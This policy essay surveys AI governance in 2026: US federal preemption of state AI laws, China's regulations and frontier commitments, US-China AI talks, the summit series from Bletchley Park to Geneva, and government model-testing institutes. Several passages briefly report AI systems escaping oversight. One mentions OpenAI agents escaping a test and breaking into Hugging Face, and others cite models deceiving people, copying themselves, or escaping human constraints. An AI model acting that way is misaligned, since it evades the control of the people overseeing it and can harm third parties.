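EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move of this kind since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is clearly right about an executive order, because only valid federal law can displace state law. An agency can sometimes displace state law if Congress has authorized it to, but Congress has passed no general AI statute that does so. Even if the laws survive, lawsuits and funding threats can make legislators more cautious.

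The argument that state laws create a patchwork of rules is fairly weak for frontier safety. California's and New York's laws apply to mostly the same few companies, which can afford lawyers, and New York rewrote its act to resemble California's. The argument is stronger for state rules on chatbots or hiring software, which affect many smaller businesses.

Congress could also offer the states' supporters something in return for limiting state laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes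 into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, despite Trahan's involvement. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Beier and MacCarthy support the draft's audits but criticise its attempt to separate companies that develop AI from those that deploy it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do both.

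Beier and MacCarthy would give the federal government sole authority over existential risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks, and leave consumer protection, privacy and injury claims to the states. This is narrower than a general freeze, but it would remove much of the purpose of SB 53, which mainly addresses catastrophic dangers of that kind. It would also make the federal government's conduct more important. Beier and MacCarthy accept this, and argue that any new law must also restrict the export powers that the Commerce Department used in June, because otherwise the executive could ignore the new process.

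### The midterms and a lawsuit to halt development

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 House seats for Democrats against 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats against 44. The law firm describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates from both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The frontier laws focus mainly on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the result is not a clear mandate for any particular frontier safety bill.

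In September, before the election, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI development. Proposals already include a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. From January 2027, the new majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent. WilmerHale expects them to ask how companies test models before release and how officials handle AI policy. Enacting a new law would be harder because the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

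A broad ban on state AI laws now looks less likely, although a Democratic Congress that passed a strong federal law might also want that law to replace the states' rules. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

Some campaigners have asked a court to act without waiting for legislators. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that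 AI could threaten humanity.

California courts can order a business to stop an unfair practice, which is the kind of remedy the plaintiffs want, but they face serious obstacles. Under the state's main unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. The companies can also argue that California considered limiting dangerous releases in SB 1047 and chose disclosure instead. A judge would then have to decide whether general business law allows a court to impose a much stricter limit than the one the governor vetoed.

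## China's commitments, its new organisation and its talks with Washington

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment before releasing them. The White House, California and New York all decided against such a requirement. The assessment mainly concerns the content a model produces. Chinese policy addresses weapons and loss of control through guidance documents and company promises, which carry no penalties.

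### Who decides

The Communist Party's leaders set priorities, and ministries, standards committees and industry bodies turn them into rules, tests and promises. The examples in the table come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

| Body | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo, the party's top leadership | Sets the direction | In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI |
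| State Council, China's cabinet | Writes national plans | Its February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Issues binding rules for public AI services | The 2023 rules on registration and assessment |
| TC260, a national standards committee | Writes standards and guidance | The AI Safety Governance Framework |
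| AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body | Gathers promises from companies | The December 2024 safety commitments |

The 2023 rules apply to AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. To pass the assessment, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably reliable. A national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into 31 categories of risk. The categories cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, so a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon could probably still pass.

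Companies have some influence over this system. Staff from DeepSeek and Alibaba helped write an article in *Science* that praised the rules as friendly to innovation and called for a single AI law. The state also has mixed motives because, as the legal scholar Zhang points out, it makes AI policy and regulates the industry while also investing in it, supplying it and buying from it.

### How extreme risks entered official documents

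TC260 and CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, released their AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The risks it covers include the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the loss of human control and the misuse of open-source models. That month an international group of experts, including the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang, called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Another signatory, Xue Lan, has an official role as chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance.

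TC260 went further in its September 2025 revision of the framework, making the prevention of loss of control a principle and calling for wider agreement on tackling the problem together. It also warned that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because AI models absorb it during training. Separate guidelines issued the same month sort AI security incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and advise companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically.

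The framework is not binding. Non-binding guidance in China can later become a mandatory standard, but developers did not yet have to address the warnings about weapons and loss of control before releasing a model.

Chinese regulators can act quickly without such a rule. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies, and CNCERT warned that it could misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Officials used powers they already had, as American officials did in the hold on Fable 5. Their stated reason was data security, a much more familiar problem than an AI system escaping human control.

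### What Chinese companies promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Assess safety before models and services become public |
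| Tests over a model's life | Assess risks at each stage | Test continuously, including by red-teaming and by checking the model's alignment |
| Response to problems | Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold | Set up a system for managing vulnerabilities and other risks, and fix them promptly |
| Intolerable risk | Set thresholds for severe risks | None reported |
| Duty to stop | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | None reported |

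The promises on testing are similar, though the Chinese text is more specific about methods. They differ mainly in what should happen after a bad result. A Chinese signatory promises to manage and fix the problem, but does not promise to withhold the model. Fixing works well for an ordinary software flaw, but less well for a dangerous ability that comes from the model's general knowledge of biology, because a developer may be unable to remove it.

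The commitments were revised in July 2025 to include more assessment of the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. "Frontier fields" may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the term is vague enough for a company to choose a much milder meaning.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that studies AI safety in China, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Companies may test more than they disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results.

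In July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI to write the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework, as an example for other developers. It has two levels of threshold for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. If a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add protection and oversight before going further. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict its release or further development. One red line in biology is a model making it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents, and the framework recommends specific tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills.

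Chinese regulators therefore have a domestic system of thresholds that they could make compulsory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that they require developers to have frontier safety policies and to test for catastrophic risks. Regulators could easily enforce this through the assessment that companies already need to pass before release.

### The turn in late 2026

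On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The April 2025 standard already covers AI systems from the collection of training data to monitoring after release, but it is only a recommendation and leaves out the most extreme dangers. The new plan will matter most for frontier safety if it makes the standards mandatory or extends them to those dangers.

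The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to raise, though it does not bind companies.

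The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), also published in November, took a more cautious view. It judged crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems to be the most pressing risks, and said the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe were still poorly understood. It still recommended that developers set capability thresholds in advance, test for dangerous abilities before release and keep a way to shut systems down wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its writing group came mostly from Chinese research institutions, and companies including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax contributed, but the report does not represent the position of any country.

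### How seriously does China take extreme risk?

Scholars who doubt that extreme risk is a priority in China can point to the binding rules. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, has argued that the government implicitly ranks control of information first among AI risks. Other researchers have also found that Chinese AI regulation emphasises content. This reading explains why officials check a chatbot's political output before release but leave testing for weapons and loss-of-control risks to the developer.

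The opposite reading relies on how extreme risks moved, within about two years, from a technical committee's draft to the national emergency plan and then to the party's main journal. Leaders who saw these risks only as a foreign concern would have little reason to put AI on a domestic list of possible disasters.

Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a private meeting in July 2026 disagreed about when Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously. Some thought this would happen only once there was evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. Others thought recent American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change policymakers' minds. The *Qiushi* essay, published four months later, supports the second view.

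The evidence best supports a view between these two. Chinese officials seem to regard extreme risk as real and increasingly urgent, but they have not yet made companies do much to reduce it. Requiring dangerous-capability tests in the existing assessment would be much stronger evidence of their priorities than another warning.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. At the 2026 conference, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

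Chinese officials describe the new organisation as a platform for countries to innovate together. They say China will help its partners build their own AI capabilities and close the "intelligence gap", unlike countries that keep the technology within an exclusive club. Asia Times (2026) counted partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, mostly in the Global South. This count matches the 29 signatories if China is one of them.

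No Western country signed, and few African countries did. Participants in the July meeting said that the members were concentrated among large emerging economies and that few had sent high-level representatives. They saw the launch more as a public-image exercise than as a source of clear commitments. Low African participation is awkward for an organisation that promises to help countries with less access to AI, although more countries may still join.

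China has several reasons to put access and capacity-building first. An offer of technology and training is more immediately useful to countries without frontier developers than a debate about thresholds. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a Chinese-led group, also argues that export controls and technological blockades leave countries less able and less willing to take part in governing AI. A country without trained evaluators, for instance, can attend a meeting on frontier risk but has to rely on other people's results.

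The offer also serves Chinese interests, because it creates users for Chinese models and gives China a leading role in an organisation that the United States does not control. American policy has made the offer more attractive. Since the hold on Fable 5, many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, have wanted reassurance that they will keep access to frontier models. Participants in the July meeting feared that Pax Silica and the new Chinese-led organisation would together split other countries into two camps.

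Wider access to AI can conflict with safety. Some of the July participants thought that China had done more to build other countries' capabilities by releasing open models than through diplomacy. A university in a poorer country can download, study and adapt such a model without permission. Criminals can do the same, a risk that China's own governance framework recognises. Chinese companies have recently begun to release some models in stages, but Tanner and colleagues' participants attributed this to commercial pressure.

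At the 2026 conference, China's economic planning agency released an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. Safety is therefore only one of several subjects on China's international agenda. The new organisation has no known role in testing frontier models or deciding when one is too dangerous to release.

### Talks with Washington before September 2026

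American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, with support from four other agencies, while the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

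Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the next round of talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

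The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson talked about developing AI and improving its governance, but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

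### What the two sides put in writing

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two texts that largely agree, one from each government. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes both.

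The texts use different names for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and used that term in the name of the talks. The Chinese text refers to "AI" throughout. The difference is mostly political branding, but it could cause confusion because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans, while the White House uses its term for AI in general.

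The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Much of what reporters then described as agreed came from remarks by American officials.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Announced in September | Announced in September | Yes, on both sides |
| Channel for incidents | Announced in September | Announced in September | Yes, on both sides |
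| The name "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to it | The September text uses "AI" | Only on the American side |
| Humans in military AI decisions | Bessent said both leaders agreed | The November statement does not mention it | No |

Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is much broader than the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer, because a human could be "involved" by approving each strike or merely by switching on a system that then chose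 its own targets. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, includes one sentence from Xi on AI safety. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to write an action plan, but for their relationship as a whole. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that they also agreed on basic safety limits for AI, but the Xinhua account does not mention this agreement.

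Xi's sentence is consistent with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it. China may have accepted the military point in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control into something more specific. Without a text that both governments accept, neither can easily hold the other to the understanding.

### What the dialogue could do

The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on little else. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese firm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick message from Washington could prevent a dangerous response. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, while preparing for the September summit, American officials proposed alerts for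 AI incidents that threaten national security.

However, the September texts do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Each government can therefore decide whether an event is serious enough to report. An official who reports one would also have to admit to the country's main rival that something went wrong at a leading domestic company. A short list of events that always require a call, such as an AI agent entering critical infrastructure in the other country, would make not reporting them harder to justify.

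Both September texts included a promise of another exchange by the end of November. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, so it does not show whether the exchange took place.

The two governments also disagree about where talks should lead. China supports a global system centred on the United Nations. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Preventing accidents and keeping dangerous models from criminals are realistic subjects for such talks,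 because neither government has to slow its own developers to make progress on them.

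## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United States and China both signed the declaration at the first international AI summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. More than three times as many countries signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 as had signed the one at Bletchley Park, but the word "risk" no longer appeared in it.

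### How a host sets the agenda

The summits have no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) explains that the host has usually chosen the guests and the subjects, and that the focus has followed the host's national priorities more than any common theme.

A summit's host can shape the agenda in four main ways. It chooses a title that signals the meeting's purpose and a guest list that determines who can object. It can add side events on subjects the leaders might never discuss. It also organises the drafting of the final text, most of which governments settle before the summit.

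The EU's member states approved the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the leaders met, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft of the New Delhi declaration from nine days before the final version. The two versions differ only in small corrections of grammar and spelling and in the names of the signatories, for which the draft had "A", "B" and "C". The draft was labelled "revised", so governments may have won changes earlier, but the summit itself did not alter the substance.

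### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the meeting's purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British AI summit to a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 proposed one in London on the ethical use of AI. The committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Five years later, after the release of ChatGPT, the government used a summit to discuss the kind of danger the committee had played down. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's direct influence over AI companies, the EU's power over a large market and China's economic weight. Hosting a summit gave it another way to influence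 AI policy.

All the participating governments, 28 countries and the EU, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, including tools for safety testing. They did not set any thresholds or require anything of developers. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

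Britain invited a smaller group to the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. Ten governments, including its own, and the EU met AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss safety testing, as the chair's statement *Safety Testing* (2023) records. China, which had helped to name the risks in the summit's declaration, took no part in this discussion.

### Seoul, May 2024

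South Korea and Britain jointly chaired the second summit and dropped "safety" from its title. The official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives the leaders' session the subtitle "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". Safety became one of three priorities, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement by ministers, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley Park, did not sign the ministers' statement either. The statement gives no reasons for these omissions.

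The wider theme did not stop ministers from producing the most detailed account of severe risk in any of the four main texts. They described two examples:

- a model that gives meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons;
- a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

Ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This plan was the closest the summits came to a common government view of what is too dangerous. At the same meeting, companies promised to write their own thresholds.

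### Paris, February 2025

France held the AI Action Summit, which India co-chaired. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* lists three objectives: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI; less environmental damage; and effective and inclusive global governance.

France also made the preparations much broader. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups that met for seven months. The IEEE Computer Society describes a week-long programme, with two days on science and a cultural weekend before the leaders' meeting. France's economic interest as host was also plain. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* presents France as "a global leader in artificial intelligence" in a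 chapter that comes before the one on the summit itself.

In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement. The only risk they named was to "information integrity", broadly the reliability of public information. They praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that discussions of AI risks had been sidelined. A note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

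The United States and Britain did not sign. Reuters reported that the American government gave no immediate explanation, while a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would sign only initiatives in its national interest. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) later linked the American refusal to a warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

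### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. India organised the programme around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and economic growth.

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as signatories, along with the EU and IFAD, a UN agency that finances farming. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed. Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, are not on the list, but their absence does not prove that they refused to sign.

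The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". In the passage closest to these topics, on "secure and trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in fewer than 1,000 words.

The United States could sign partly because the text consisted of voluntary measures and referred to respecting national sovereignty. This did not conflict with the US position. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today.

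In Seoul, companies promised not to release models whose risks they could not control. The new promises companies made in New Delhi instead concerned evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

### The four texts side by side

The table compares the main text from each summit, using the ministers' statement for Seoul because it had about as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration. The percentages are the approximate share of each text's words on each subject, with each sentence counted under its main subject.

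| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed, besides the EU | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| Share of the text on frontier AI or severe harm | 45% | 35% | Under 5% | None |
| Uses of "risk", including "risks" and "risk-based" | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Access to AI | One sentence on helping developing countries | A section on inclusivity | The first of six priorities, and a new platform for public interest AI | Two of seven thematic sections |
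| Growth and innovation | A few passing references | A section on innovation | Two of six priorities | One section on growth and another on skills |

Word counts measure attention, not results. The Seoul statement refers to risk most often, but its plan for common thresholds was missing from the leaders' text nine months later. The change in attention is still too large for drafting style to explain.

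### Why the agenda widened

Participation grew from 28 countries at Bletchley Park to over 100 in Paris. Most of these countries have no frontier developer, so access to AI concerns them more immediately than when a laboratory should stop developing a model. Larger groups also find it harder to agree on demanding commitments. Velasco and colleagues list diluted outcomes among the dangers of opening the summits to every country.

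The hosts also had their own reasons. France wanted to promote its AI industry, and India wanted to promote development and investment. The headline of Nolan's report on the New Delhi summit included both the declaration and a "$200 billion boost".

The change of government in Washington mattered, but it came too late to have started the shift. The Biden administration signed at both Bletchley Park and Seoul, and the Trump administration refused to sign in Paris three weeks after taking office. But South Korea and Britain had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda in May 2024, and the French and Indian working group must have started by about July 2024, months before the American election. The new administration probably had more effect on the New Delhi summit, where any text with common thresholds would have risked losing the American signature.

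Some critics objected that governments at the early summits were discussing possible catastrophes while AI was already harming people through biased decisions, invasions of privacy and disinformation. The signatories at Bletchley Park did call bias, privacy and fairness "critically important", but their programme of work was about frontier risk, so the critics had a fair complaint about priorities.

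The Paris statement partly addressed concerns about present harms, with passages on human rights, gender equality, consumer protection, jobs and energy. The New Delhi declaration recognises AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, but it does not mention bias, discrimination, privacy or human rights. Concern for present harms can explain much of the Paris agenda, but it cannot explain why the New Delhi declaration leaves out future harms and most present ones.

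### The case for a narrow summit

In a January 2025 memo, just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues argued that no other forum was devoted specifically to the most capable AI systems. The G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN discuss AI more generally. Governments can therefore discuss skills or digital access elsewhere, including in the UN's separate dialogue on AI. If the summits stop discussing extreme risks, those risks may have no regular place on any leaders' agenda. The memo also warns that a broad scope could draw the summits into other disputes, such as how to regulate social media.

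The main argument against limiting a summit to a small group of rich states is that they have a weak claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since an AI catastrophe could harm people in every country. This is a good reason to invite more countries to discuss severe risk, but not to drop the subject. The 90 countries that signed the New Delhi declaration gained no influence over severe risk, because the declaration did not mention it.

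In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron, who had hosted the broad Paris summit, held separate talks on the safety of advanced AI, which supports the view that the wider summits left a gap. About 50 people took part in person or online, including heads of government and leaders of major AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

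The resulting text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), returns to frontier models and accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Six countries signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The United States and China did not sign. Leaders can evidently call a meeting on frontier risk when they want one, but this meeting did not repeat Bletchley Park's most unusual achievement, which was getting both countries to sign a text on catastrophic risk.

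### Proposals for a secretariat and a fixed agenda

Velasco and colleagues want to keep frontier safety on the agenda whoever is hosting. They would divide the summits into two tracks:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governing the most advanced AI | Using AI in the public interest |
| Participants | A core group of leading AI countries, with major developers as possible observers | A wider range of countries |
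| Who sets the agenda | A committee of the core countries, under a plan covering several years | The host |

A small permanent team would keep records and follow up on promises, alongside staff appointed by each host. The previous, current and next hosts would work together. The core countries would choose hosts through bids two years in advance, rotating between regions where possible. Officials and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress.

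Such a system might have made the Seoul plan on thresholds less likely to lapse. A permanent team could have asked governments for their proposals, and France could not have dropped the subject from Track 1 on its own. But the memo acknowledges that leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it to suit their country, and that strict rules could weaken that motive. A secretariat also cannot make governments agree. If the United States opposed common thresholds, a committee that included it would probably not adopt them.

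The proposed membership is another weakness. The memo suggests 15 countries and the EU for Track 1, including the United States, China and India, but none from Africa or Latin America. Switzerland is also missing, so under the proposed rules it could not bid to host, although the memo recommends neutral venues and Switzerland is an obvious one. Some of the memo's authors work at Google DeepMind, whose industry would gain a regular role in the talks. The memo states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

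### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, sets out two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is back among the stated aims, but it concerns how people use AI, and neither priority mentions frontier models or severe risk.

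The host country remains in charge of the summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) assigns preparations to a Swiss ministry and overall coordination to Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The government has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda or the political outcome. This is a useful safeguard because AI companies are likely sponsors as well as a subject of the discussion.

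Switzerland wants to present itself as a centre of research and innovation and to give attention to human rights, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that it also plans to stress the participation of developing countries. Contributors to a consultation described in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) asked for practical tools that would remain useful after the summit.

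One part of the Velasco proposal is already happening informally. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss president, while in New Delhi, announced plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028. The Swiss government has left its priorities open to new developments and invited governments, companies, researchers and civil society to consultations before its summit. Countries that want severe risk back on the agenda can propose it at those consultations, before drafting ends.

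## Government testing institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Britain launched the first state-backed institute for testing advanced AI models at the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same week, and the governments at the summit asked for an international scientific report on AI safety. Governments have used the two institutes to shape the agenda by choosing which abilities to measure and which research to fund, although neither institute can set a legal threshold or stop a model's release.

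### How officials get to test an unreleased model

The British and American institutes test models before release under agreements that developers sign voluntarily. A developer can refuse at almost every step.

| Step | What happens | What the developer can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | The developer and the institute agree terms for testing and joint research | To sign |
| Access to a model | The developer provides an unreleased model, often with safeguards reduced or removed | To hand over a particular model, or to remove its safeguards |
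| Choice of risks | The institute decides what to look for, such as help with cyberattacks | Nothing directly, but some tests need access that only the developer can give |
| Testing | Officials run the tests, sometimes in classified facilities | To continue or extend access |
| Report to the developer | Officials explain the weaknesses they found | To fix them or delay the release |
| Publication | The institute may publish a summary | To publish the results itself |

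Officials ask for models without safeguards because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, and a user who gets around the safeguards could obtain that answer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide such models, and experts from across the US government may join the tests. In classified facilities, these experts can use information about weapons that a company could not legally see.

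In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They published their report about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so customers who decided whether to adopt it during those weeks did not have the findings.

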